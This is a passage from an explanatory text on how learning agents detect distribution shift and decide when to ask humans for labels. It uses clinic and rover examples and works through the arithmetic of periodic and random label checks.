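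These experiments tested whether agents could predict the effects of their actions in an environment with fixed rules. Comparing each prediction with the result of the action could in principle reveal a shift, for example if a payment no longer triggered a delivery, but Song and Cai did not change the rules during a task to test this.

### When to ask for labels or help

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, distinguished detecting a shift from deciding what to do about it. They considered having the agent ask humans for information, but noted that it may not know what to ask and may not have time in an emergency. They also suggested that an agent could gather information itself, such as by moving closer to a speaker it cannot hear well, or could experiment where little is at stake.

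What to ask depends on which explanations are still possible. At the clinic, a few dozen diagnoses are usually enough to distinguish a spreading illness from pollen, but only tests outside the clinic can distinguish it from ill people being more willing to attend. The rover's slowdown is already known, so the useful question is about its motor or the road surface.

Asking is worthwhile if the answer could change what the agent does. In a causal POMDP, the agent can treat asking a question as an action whose result is the answer, and compare its value with that of other actions. But the agent calculates this value from its own beliefs, so the agent that is 99.9% sure that it has a 75% coin sees hardly any value in asking and will go on accepting bets that lose money. A rule to ask for help whenever the agent is uncertain fails in the same way, so the agent should also be able to ask when a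 separate check shows that its predictions don't match the results.

Neither rule helps with a pure concept shift if the agent receives no labels, because any rule based on its inputs and predictions then triggers requests exactly as often as before. An agent that asks for labels only when it is uncertain can still miss the shift. If a new definition of an illness affects patients whose diagnoses the model predicts confidently, the clinic will not request the diagnoses that would reveal the change.

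The agent can still ask for new labels because time has passed. Suppose it assumes that each day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a shift it cannot see. Without new labels, the probability that a shift has happened rises to 3% after 30 days and 10% after 100. If a check is worthwhile once this probability reaches 5%, the agent should ask for labels about every 51 days. A shift does not make the agent ask any sooner, so it may go unnoticed for weeks.

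The clinic could instead keep requesting diagnoses for a small random share of patients. If the model's error rate rose from 10% to 20%, the clinic would need 70 to 80 random diagnoses for an 80% chance of noticing, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. With 200 patients a day, collecting that many would take five to six weeks if the clinic checked 1% of patients, or about a week if it checked 5%.
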